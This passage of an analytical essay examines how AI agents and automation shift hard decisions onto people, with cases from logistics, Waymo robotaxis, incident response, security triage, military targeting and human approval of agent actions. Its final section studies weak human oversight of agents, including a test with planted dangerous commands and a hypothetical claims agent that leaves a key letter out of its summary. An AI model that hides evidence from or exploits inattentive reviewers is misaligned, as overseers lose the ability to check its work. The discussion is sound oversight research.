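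According to MarketBeat's account of C.H. Robinson's results for late 2025, the company's North American trucking business has increased the number of shipments per person per day by more than 40% since the end of 2022. The company's average headcount fell by 12.9% in a year, according to the same account, partly because it sold its European trucking business. C.H. Robinson says it aims to "decouple headcount from volume growth".

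The agents can't account for the whole productivity gain. ChatGPT was only a month old at the end of 2022, and the company has also been redesigning its procedures to remove waste. Whatever the cause, each person now handles 1.4 times as many shipments. If the share of hard cases hasn't changed, the agents must settle 29% of them (1 − 1/1.4) to keep the number per person the same. C.H. Robinson doesn't publish how many exceptions its staff handle, so we can't tell whether the agents settle that many.

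C.H. Robinson gives the most detail about missed pickups, when a carrier was due to collect freight and nothing confirms that it did. In a presentation at Northwestern University, the company showed an agent phoning the carrier to ask (C.H. Robinson, 2026). If the carrier collected the freight, the agent records the time. If the goods weren't ready, someone has to work out what to do next, and the workflow can pass exceptions to a person.

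Trucking Dive reports that agents now make 95% of these checks, saving over 350 hours of work a day, or about 44 full-time jobs. The company's headcount would not show this loss because the work was outsourced. Checking whether a truck came is not a hard decision. But carriers also make 42% fewer return trips to collect missed freight. A shipment that leaves on time can't cause a dispute over who pays for the delay, so the agents have probably prevented some difficult cases as well as many routine ones.

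Dave Bozeman, the chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that agents now do the work of hundreds of people who tracked loads and set appointments, and that those people are moving "up the value stack". "You don't simply add heads back into those old jobs later," he said. That policy is easier to follow in a weak freight market, like the one in which the company cut its staff. An employee whose carrier cancels can usually find another when trucks are plentiful, but during a shortage she may have to choose which of two customers gets the only truck, with fewer colleagues to help her. The company's figures fit the relocation argument, but figures from a busy year would test it much better.

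### What a robotaxi's remote assistants decide

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its cars do all ordinary driving without human help. When the software has low confidence in a decision, such as which lane to use around an obstruction, it sends a question to a remote human assistant, who looks at the car's camera images and answers.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says its remote assistants don't watch the cars continuously and the software can reject their advice. A specialised team in the United States deals with crashes and emergency services. Only that team could move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff have more control and can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

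The latest ratio Waymo has given is from February 2026, when it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo was recalling its entire fleet, which had grown to 4,488 vehicles by late November. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives a target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At the February ratio, that fleet would need about 467 assistants on duty. Seventy would be enough only if each vehicle needed 85% less help.

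The February figures also show how little time the assistants can spend on each ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, they would average less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver makes decisions throughout the ride, and the software now makes nearly all of those decisions.

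We don't know how many hard decisions are made by the remote workers who assist self-driving cars. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often these assistants step in, and all seven refused to answer. According to the report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car's software could have rejected the advice but followed it.

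### San Francisco without traffic lights

Waymo's assistants can manage 43 cars each because the cars usually need help at different times. On Saturday, 20 December 2025, hundreds of cars needed it together. Waymo later gave California's Public Utilities Commission an account of the day:

1. A fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon.
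2. The cars treated dark lights as four-way stops, as Waymo had designed them to. In some cases a car also asked an assistant to confirm that it could cross, and waited for the answer. This caused no notable problems for several hours.
3. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at junctions, which added to the congestion.
4. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back. It had already begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m., because of power cuts at its own facilities.
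5. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to go and retrieve the other cars.

Waymo (2026) notes in that filing that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. There were more than 1,500 stops, which several accounts misreport as the number of stalled cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once.

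The total amount of work was probably manageable. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. A one-minute check for every crossing, spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, would have kept about 20 assistants busy. But the checks came in what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike", and the assistants also had to help cars in other cities. The delays then made things worse. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who treated each car separately might release one that had nowhere to go.

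Most of the questions the assistants faced were not hard. A person at the junction could usually have seen in seconds that it was safe to cross, and 829 taxi drivers would have done so without waiting for anyone. Someone at Waymo faced the harder decision of whether to suspend the service early, which would strand passengers, or keep cars on the road as the streets jammed. Sam Cooper, Waymo's incident manager, told city supervisors that the company didn't pause the service at once because its protocol was to finish trips in progress. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

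Other decisions fell on people who didn't work for Waymo. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A fire crew blocked by a stalled car has to decide whether to wait for the company, find another route or move the car themselves. A count of Waymo's requests for assistance would not include these decisions.

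Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in questions from its cars about dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a whole area as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. One person's decision thus replaces hundreds of smaller ones, but it also removes a check at every crossing in the area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo improved its staffing for major incidents, although Cooper could not say how many people it had added. Since July 2026, state law has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

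Better handling of dark traffic lights would not have helped with the next two problems. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, some stalled on flooded streets. But Waymo reduced the number of cars on the road before the November storm, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Having fewer cars on the road helps with many kinds of trouble because fewer can need help at once.

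### Crashes that don't happen

We have to weigh these failures against the crashes that Waymo's cars avoid. Waymo told the supervisors that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco over the same distance. Each crash avoided spares a driver a split-second choice between braking and swerving. It also spares paramedics and surgeons decisions about how to treat the injured, and those decisions don't pass to a remote assistant or anyone else.

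The figure comes from Waymo and doesn't count harm to patients when a stalled car delays an ambulance. The cars also still make dangerous mistakes. Before the recall in November, some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Still, there are few known cases of blocked ambulances, and the reduction in serious crashes applies every day. If the figure is even roughly right, robotaxis have probably reduced the total burden of hard decisions.

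### Two companies in two storms

Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after the surge in requests began. Two older cases, neither involving AI agents, show other ways a transport company can respond when its normal system can't keep up.

Just before Christmas 2022, a winter storm forced airlines across the United States to cancel flights. Most recovered within days, but Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,900 flights over the holiday and stranded more than two million passengers. Its scheduling software could repair crew assignments after an ordinary disruption, but these cancellations came faster than it could process them, and the airline lost track of many of its pilots and flight attendants. Crews had to phone in their locations and get new assignments, and some waited on hold for hours. Schedulers matched crews to planes by hand, but further cancellations kept undoing their work.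 Southwest eventually flew only about a third of its schedule for several days while it moved crews and planes back into position.

The software had let a small group of schedulers assign crews for a very large airline. When it failed, they had to make all its usual assignments themselves at once. Many were hard because sending a crew to rescue one flight could ground another, and nobody had reliable information.

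A researcher named Deary studied a large transportation firm that distributed its decisions more widely during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. As the storm approached New York, the firm set up temporary teams to analyse the weather's likely effects, and local command centres where people from different departments planned together. Managers let the staff closest to each problem act without waiting for approval. They suspended normal cost controls where these conflicted with safety, and tried not to overload busy people with requests to coordinate. The firm had developed these methods before Sandy because surprises were a normal part of its business.

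In the first section's formula, a company in a surge can reduce the volume of work V, raise the share *a* of hard cases that machines settle, or increase the number of people S who decide. Southwest cut V, but only after several days of chaos. Waymo also cut V, and its blackout marking now raises *a* by letting the cars settle more cases. The firm in Deary's study increased S, so each person had fewer decisions to make even though the storm created more.

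Giving front-line staff more authority would not have been enough to rescue Southwest. A pilot in Denver doesn't know which plane most needs a crew, and if every pilot chose independently, three might turn up for the same flight. Local authority works best for problems that people can solve separately, such as whether to close a depot before the water arrives. Deary's case is also a success story, and we don't know what the firm's approach cost or how a similar firm that kept its usual controls fared in the same storm.

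### Relocation, reduction or higher tempo

| Case | What happened to hard decisions |
|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | No evidence either way; the tempo rose |
| C.H. Robinson | Relocation is possible, but the company publishes no count of exceptions |
| Robotaxis on an ordinary day | Reduction, if Waymo's crash figures are roughly right |
| Robotaxis in the blackout | Relocation to Waymo's managers and to emergency services |
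| Southwest in 2022 | Relocation from software to a small group of schedulers |
| The transport firm in Hurricane Sandy | Managers deliberately spread the decisions over more people |

Robotaxis appear twice because they can reduce the burden over a year and still relocate it for an evening. The people who benefit from fewer crashes are mostly not the ones who deal with the blocked streets. A city could reasonably accept this trade-off, but its fire department would still need enough staff for an evening when the cars stop.

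## Evidence from operations centres

Waymo's remote assistants work in an operations centre, a room or team that watches a system and responds when it fails. Other companies run such centres for software, computer security and customer calls, and armies run them to find targets. AI agents are well suited to the routine work, such as sorting alarms. The hard part is often deciding quickly, with poor information, whether to stop something valuable.

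### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The software was not an AI agent, but like an agent it could act much faster than the people responsible for it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American market regulator, gives the sequence:

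1. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
2. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
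3. The market opened at 9:30. The old function kept sending orders even after the exchanges had filled them, and 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades.
4. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. Their monitoring tool ran late and did not show the account's limit.
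5. The technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers too.
6. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders.

Resilience engineers say that Knight's technical staff took too long to tell upper management that they did not understand the problem and that the only option left was to stop trading. By the time managers agreed, the firm was practically bankrupt. But the SEC found that senior staff saw the position growing as soon as the market opened, so some senior people knew early that something was wrong, although not what it was. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

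Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. Suppose a ten-minute halt would have cost it $1 million in lost business. Trading through those ten minutes would have cost $100 million if the fault was real, so a halt was worthwhile once the chance of a real fault passed 1%. Nobody had these figures that morning, but the firm could have made a rough estimate in advance and written down a rule for when to halt.

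Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. At the morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. An automatic halt would have taken the most urgent decision away from people, much as the F-16's computer does when it pulls the aircraft up. Someone would still have had to decide when to resume trading, but Knight would not have been losing $10 million a minute in the meantime.

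### Who gets the difficult incidents

Software companies were sending their hardest incidents to a few experts long before AI agents could handle the rest. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on a workshop in New York in March 2017, where about 20 people, including engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX, compared incidents they had caught before they became outages. First-line staff dealt with routine alerts, such as a disk slowly filling up. They called in experts when their own attempts had failed, so the experts mostly saw difficult problems. The experts also first had to find out what colleagues had already tried.

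In one of these incidents, engineers wanted to set up a single test server, but an automatic process began installing an incompatible program on several hundred machines, a few at a time. As machines dropped out, the team had to ask "how many machines could we lose as we diagnose the issue?" The site stayed up because the updating process had broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

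Decisions like this are hard partly because of how people judge them afterwards. A firm that stays closed for a morning because it can't show that its system is working correctly is certain to lose business. If it avoids a disaster that way, nobody sees the disaster, and colleagues may call the decision overcautious. SNAFUcatchers observe that such sacrifices attract criticism even when they succeed. Maguire and Nash (2024), in *Hard Choices, Tight Timelines*, note that senior managers are also actively involved in these trade-offs during major incidents. An AI agent might give them a diagnosis sooner, but they would still be accountable for the lost business.

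The companies at the workshop picked their own cases, all of which ended well, so we can't tell from the report how many hard decisions an expert faces or how often experts get them wrong.

In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) analysed 189 reports of software incidents involving automation. They were selected from 459 reports found by searching the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 incident reports that Nash runs, for terms such as "automated" and "load balancing". Automation sometimes detected the problem or helped to fix it, and sometimes caused it or got in the way of the repair. People had to step in during 75% of the incidents analysed.

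One example from the New York workshop shows automation hindering engineers. At one company, a program recorded every command engineers typed, for auditors. When the logging system jammed, the program made even simple commands take minutes, just when engineers needed them to find the fault.

Like the aviation incidents that Woods summarises, the VOID reports mostly leave out the times when automation worked, so the VOID figure doesn't mean that automation fails three times in four. If automation silently fixes 990 of every 1,000 faults and the other 10 become incidents, people who have to resolve 75% of those incidents deal with fewer than 8 of the original 1,000 faults. We therefore can't tell from the reports whether people now face more hard decisions than before.

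### Faster recovery, but nearly as much work

Meta uses an AI agent called Diviner to investigate failures in its recommendation and ranking systems. A fault in one service often shows up as a symptom in another, so engineers normally have to bring together experts from several teams. Diviner tests several explanations at once, and its own early alerts give it about half an hour's head start on the engineers. It can't change the systems it investigates, and engineers decide how to stop the damage.

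Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diviner*, report that the time from detecting a problem to bringing it under control was about 52% lower in incidents where engineers had the agent's help. The estimated effort that people put in before that point was only about 15% lower. If time falls to 0.48 of its old level and effort to 0.85, effort per minute changes by a factor of

0.85 / 0.48 = 1.77

so each minute of an incident contains about 77% more work.

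This looks like the faster pace that people who worry about relocation expect. It may not be as unpleasant as it sounds, because engineers probably used to spend many of the lost minutes waiting for an expert to join or a query to finish. The same ratio would appear if more people worked at the same time and nobody worked harder. The comparison is also observational, so the incidents handled with Diviner's help may have been quicker to fix anyway.

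Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta scored and gave a useful direction in 60%. In the remaining 40%, engineers had to recognise under pressure that its answer was not helping. Ghosh and colleagues consider a plausible answer without evidence worse than no answer, because it can mislead engineers. Diviner is therefore designed to give a partial assessment and list the gaps when it lacks evidence.

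A smaller study at Amazon shows how little a fast diagnosis can matter. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, gave an agent to a team of eight engineers who took turns to be on call. When a ticket arrived, the agent looked up the team's written procedures, searched the logs and posted a first assessment, usually within 36 seconds. After eight weeks, the researchers added a second step in which the agent reviewed each resolved ticket and suggested improvements to the procedures. Adding up their weekly figures gives these averages:

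| | First 8 weeks | Next 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets per week | 9.6 | 17.2 |
| Days to resolve a ticket from an automatic alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Days to resolve a ticket from a customer | 7.8 | 9.6 |

D'Antonio and Xie point to a fall in resolution times after the third week, but the improvement did not last. A diagnosis that arrives in 36 seconds can't shorten a four-day ticket by much. More encouragingly, the number of tickets rose by almost 80% while each took only slightly longer. The agent may have helped the team absorb the increase, or several tickets may have come from the same fault. There are no figures from before the agent was deployed, and the agent used a model from early 2025 that is far weaker than current ones.

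The best evidence against relocation in this field comes from another Meta system, which investigates alerts automatically. *DrP* (2025) compares the steps an engineer takes with and without the system in three kinds of investigation. The system cut the steps to a quarter in the simplest case and to a twentieth in the most complex, and the engineer only had to read the results. According to *DrP*, junior engineers can now handle complex investigations, and experts can work on other projects. In the first section's formula, this raises S, the number of people who can decide, so each person's share of the hard cases falls. But reading a result counts as one step even if deciding what to do about it takes an hour, and a junior engineer will still need an expert when the result is wrong.

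In network operations, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system that resolves some incidents without human approval. Incidents move from supervised to fully automatic handling as the agent's procedures for them prove reliable. This made resolving well-understood incidents about a hundred times faster. Far fewer incidents now need a person, and engineers can concentrate on failures nobody has seen before. As with the radiologists in the MASAI trial, the load on each engineer depends on whether the company keeps the whole team or cuts it in proportion to the work.

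AI can also cause incidents. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed describes a team trying to fix a fault in a service written in Go, a programming language its members hardly knew. They asked an AI to translate a small piece of working code from another language into Go. They could not review the result properly, it came without tests, and it set off a second incident. Reed, who manages incident response at the financial company Chime, thinks this made the whole episode two or three times as long, but says he can't prove it. If the team had mentioned that it was using AI, the person coordinating the response would probably have found someone who knew Go.

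Reed also says that AI's main effect on his own work is "more incidents, because we're generating more code". If he is right, developers' extra output becomes extra work for whoever is on call, including people who never use AI to write code. In Google's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, Nash predicts more broadly that more AI will require more experts. That prediction fits Reed's experience better than Meta's. One difference is that Meta's engineers had built their own knowledge of each service into the tools, while Reed's team used AI to make up for knowledge it didn't have.

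### Security teams and their attackers

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers for signs of a break-in. Its software raises many more alerts than there are attacks, and analysts have to work out which alerts matter. AI can close the obvious false alarms and pass on the rest, which changes the cases analysts see. Analysts can also ask a language model to explain a strange command or summarise a log, which speeds up their work on each case but leaves the judgement to them.

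Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of them from real attacks, and an analyst needs a minute to check each alert. An AI closes 95% of the false alarms and passes on 95% of the real attacks. The alerts it passes on take ten minutes each, because it has already closed the ones an analyst could settle quickly. The last column shows what happens if attackers also start using AI, and both attacks and false alarms double.

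| | No AI | AI triage | AI triage, twice the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reach analysts | 10,000 | 518 | 1,036 |
| Real attacks among them | 20 | 19 | 38 |
| Real attacks the AI closes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Analysts' hours | 167 | 86 | 173 |

Triage removes 95% of the alerts but only about half of the work. Fewer than 4% of the alerts that reach analysts are real attacks, so analysts still mostly look at false alarms, though more convincing ones. After the doubling, the centre is slightly busier than before it had any AI.

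Most of the hard decisions come from real attacks. If an intruder may have reached a hospital's patient records, someone has to decide whether to disconnect them. Disconnecting them stops the intruder but leaves doctors without the records, perhaps unnecessarily. In the example, triage only reduces the number of these decisions from 20 to 19, while attackers double it. AI-assisted attacks did rise sharply in the autumn of 2026.

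This growth in demand comes from attackers' new capacity, and it reaches a security team whether or not the team has any AI. It therefore differs from the law of stretched systems, in which managers use up new capacity. Comparing analysts' workload before and after they got an AI tool would be misleading in a year like 2026. If the workload rose by half, it might have doubled without the tool. A fair test would compare similar organisations in the same months, some with AI triage and some without.

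Attackers also respond to the defence. An intruder can try different methods until one produces alerts that the triage system closes, whereas tumours do not adapt to mammography screening. The agent's error rate on real attacks may then rise while its results on old test cases stay the same. Intruders can also attack when few analysts are on duty, such as on a holiday weekend, or set off hundreds of alerts to hide the one that matters. The queueing formulas in an earlier section assume that alerts arrive at random, so they are too optimistic when an attacker is trying to lengthen the queue.

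Unlike most other operations centres, cyber defenders can use agents to remove the causes of incidents. An agent that finds and repairs a flaw in a program before anyone exploits it prevents every incident that the flaw would have caused. This reduces the total burden, whereas triage only sorts incidents. An organisation benefits only if it installs the repair in time, and deciding whether to interrupt a critical system to do so can also be hard.

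### Calls to companies and emergency services

A customer who asks for a manager passes the case to someone with more authority, much as an AI agent does in a handover. Such requests are therefore a useful but rough measure of where difficult cases end up. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its customer-support workers an AI tool that suggested replies. The workers resolved more problems per hour, the least experienced improved the most, and customers asked for a manager less often.

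This is evidence against relocation. The tool did not take the easy conversations away, so the fall can't come from a change in the mix of cases. The tool seems to have helped new workers handle customers as experienced ones do, and fewer conversations went wrong as a result. Answering customers faster also doesn't give them more problems. If the number of conversations stays the same and a smaller share reach a manager, managers have less to do.

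The tool only gave advice, so Ide and Talamàs's caution applies, and AI agents that answer customers themselves may not have the same effect. Also, not every request for a manager involves a hard decision. Some customers want a refund that the rules clearly forbid, and some are just angry.

A company that replaces advice with a chatbot can easily misread the same measure. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 daily callers ask for a manager, which is 5%. A chatbot then settles 600 simple calls, none of which would have gone to a manager. The same 50 requests are now 12.5% of the remaining 400 calls. The company might think its staff have become worse, although managers get as many requests as before. If it also cuts the number of staff by 60%, each remaining worker has two and a half times as many difficult callers, some of whom will already have argued with the chatbot.

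Emergency centres also take many non-emergency calls, such as noise complaints and questions about parked cars. Giving these calls to AI should help people with emergencies reach a call-taker sooner. But it also removes work that call-takers could put off when emergencies increase, and that reserve is as useful to an emergency centre as it is to a hospital.

Suppose a centre has ten call-takers. On average, five are on emergency calls, four are on other calls and one is free. In a surge, five can respond to new emergencies, because the four on other calls can put their callers on hold. An AI then takes over the other calls, and the centre cuts its staff to six. Five are still on emergency calls, so only one can respond to a surge. Utilisation, the usual measure of how stretched a centre is, has fallen from 90% to 83%, but the centre has lost four fifths of its reserve. If it kept all ten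 call-takers, it would still have five for a surge, and they would not have to put anyone on hold.

The AI must also recognise an emergency when someone calls the wrong line. For example, a caller may report that a neighbour's dog has been barking for two days and mention that the neighbour, who lives alone, isn't answering the door. If a centre gets 600 calls a day on its non-emergency line, 1% of them are emergencies, and the AI fails to recognise 5% of those, it will miss about 110 a year. Human call-takers miss some too, so the centre should compare the AI's miss rate with theirs. It also needs to check a sample of the calls the AI handled alone, since a missed emergency like this one would otherwise appear in its records as a noise complaint.

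### Fewer people to find more targets

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI-supported software to find and process targets with a small fraction of the staff such work had once needed, according to a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. This appears to be the strongest example of concentration in any operations centre, though staff numbers don't measure how many hard decisions each person faced.

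Much of a targeting staff's work is collecting reports, comparing images and copying information between systems. The hard decisions are whether a building is what it seems, whether civilians are inside and whether the military gain justifies the risk to them. Suppose a headquarters of 200 people has five who make these decisions. Software takes over most of the other work, and the headquarters shrinks to 20, including the same five. The staff has fallen by 90%, but if the number of targets is the same, each of the five has as many decisions to make as before.

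The number of targets will probably grow if finding them becomes much easier. An officer who spends six hours a day reviewing proposed strikes has 30 minutes for each if there are 12, but only three minutes if there are 120. If armed forces require a person to make every such decision, the *a* in the first section's formula is zero, and each person's load grows in proportion to the number of targets unless more people share it. Commanders in the Gulf War used most of the time and effort that technology saved them to do more, and a commander with a faster targeting system has the same reasons to do so.

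Speed can also make some of these decisions easier. If the software gathers all the recent images of a building in a minute, the officer can spend her time looking for signs of civilians instead of searching for pictures. Three minutes with good information might be better than ten with bad information, though this is unlikely to be true for judging how many lives a target is worth. A crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds to act with or without AI, so any time the software saves can only help.

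AI agents are now moving into this work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department has promised rigorous testing and oversight.

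Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they depend on assumptions that hold less well for agents. For example, an agent that remembers earlier work is not quite the same system that testers examined a month ago. When agents delegate to one another, activity speeds up and failures have consequences sooner. Richard and colleagues expect this to leave operators with more to supervise and less time to intervene. They did not test this, because measuring how well people supervise agents requires experiments with human subjects, which were outside their review. They also do not give the number of targets or the time per decision, and without those figures nobody outside the armed forces can tell how much the load on each officer has risen.

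A commander could keep that load down by limiting how many proposed strikes each officer reviews in a day. This is easier for planned strikes than in an emergency centre, where staff can't control how many people call. Some targets would escape as a result, and the commander would have to explain this to superiors who know how many the software could have found.

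## When a person approves but the agent decides

An officer who has three minutes to review each of 120 proposed strikes can approve them all in six hours. The records will show a human decision for every strike, even if the officer only ever accepted the software's proposals.

In the first section's formula, the agent settles a share *a* of the hard cases. An organisation that requires a person's approval for everything will record *a* as zero and report a heavy load on its staff. But if the staff approve the agent's proposals without reading them, the true value of *a* is close to one. The staff then make very few of the hard decisions but are still responsible for all of them.

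### How approval becomes routine

Suppose an agent at an insurer prepares 600 claims a day for one employee to approve. She works 420 minutes a day, or 42 seconds per claim, but reading a claim properly takes four minutes. She can read about 100 claims carefully and approve the other 500 in two seconds each. In the queueing models of an earlier section, those 500 claims would have waited. Here no queue forms, so a manager who watches waiting times sees no sign that she has too much work.

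The agent also chooses what the employee sees. A customer's roof has leaked, and the agent recommends refusing the claim because of poor maintenance. Its summary cites the right clause but leaves out a letter in which a builder blames a storm. The employee could check every sentence of the summary, find them all true, and still not know about the letter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own.

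Agents often draw up the options as well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops work on its own. The most common reason, at 35%, was to let the user choose between approaches it had proposed. Choosing between them is a real decision, but the user may never hear of an approach the agent left out.

Rejections then become rare. If the last 300 claims were fine, reading the next one carefully seems like a waste of time, and it usually is. Rejecting a proposal also requires an explanation, while approving it takes one click. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

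Approval fatigue can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong directions.

One of their cases is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In 2016 it failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the collision killed the driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The American road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

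Kahn and her colleagues put much of the blame on drivers who misunderstand what the system can do, and recommend standards for users' knowledge. But in the weeks before the 2016 crash, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, had tested Autopilot and admitted in an email that he drove past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He presumably understood the system's limits better than most customers, so knowledge alone doesn't seem to keep drivers attentive.

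### Telling trust from inattention

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Let e be the share of requests that are bad, d the share of bad requests that the user rejects, and f the share of good requests that the user rejects by mistake. Then

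rejection rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

If users never reject a good request, a rejection rate of 3% could mean that 3% of requests are bad and users catch them all, or that 20% are bad and users catch 15% of them. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the share of bad requests that users catch, and the simplest way to do that is to plant known errors.

In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. An automated check that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers had rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so a person reviewing everything the check let through would have caught about 5% of its mistakes.

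The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. But even if real programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41% of them, less than half of what the check caught.

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may be a selection effect, since people who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach 50.

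An insurer could use the same method. Suppose it plants 50 errors among the agent's proposals, and an employee catches 30 of them, or 60%. She also catches 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, and she missed about 8. If she rejects fewer proposals over the following year but still catches 60% of the planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If she also catches a smaller share of the planted errors, she is probably checking less carefully.

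Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations give reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend longer on complex requests and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people will adapt to any measure. For example, an employee whose manager times her reviews can leave a claim open without reading it.

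What people approve also matters. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests to run commands but 39% of the plans it shows them. Some of those rejections must come from users changing their minds, but a person can judge a plan, while the hundredth command in a session may mean little without the context of the 99 before it.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

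This is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting only partly support it. In 32% of interruptions users supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A programmer who notices that the agent has misunderstood her request may still miss a command that deletes the wrong files. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

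### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. Someone who hands the work to an agent practises it less, follows it less closely and comes to rely on shortcuts, so she catches fewer mistakes. Developers may then use her approvals to train the next version of the agent. If she approves whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer's job even harder.

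Their evidence is better for some of these steps than for others. For the loss of ability, they cite the Polish colonoscopy study, whose weaknesses an earlier section described, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study involved people overseeing an agent. They also cite self-reports, including blog posts by programmers who find the work stultifying. The closest study, which Passi also co-wrote, found that experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People can take these shortcuts without having lost any skill.

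Anthropic's experiment partly fits the argument, because the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests continued. But they may have recovered by the next morning. They were also already missing 83% of the dangerous commands at the start of a session, so most of the failure came before overseeing had had much time to wear them down.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop through training as possible, but give no example of an agent that has learned to exploit tired reviewers. They do cite research in which people preferred models that flattered them, which makes the risk credible.

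There is good evidence that people oversee agents badly, and much weaker evidence that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing. If the problem is attention, an organisation should send people fewer approval requests, but if they are losing skill, it should have them do some of the work without the agent.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent carries out a plan that the person has to follow as it unfolds. This is a good reply for agents that act continuously, but a weaker one for agents that stop and wait for approval.

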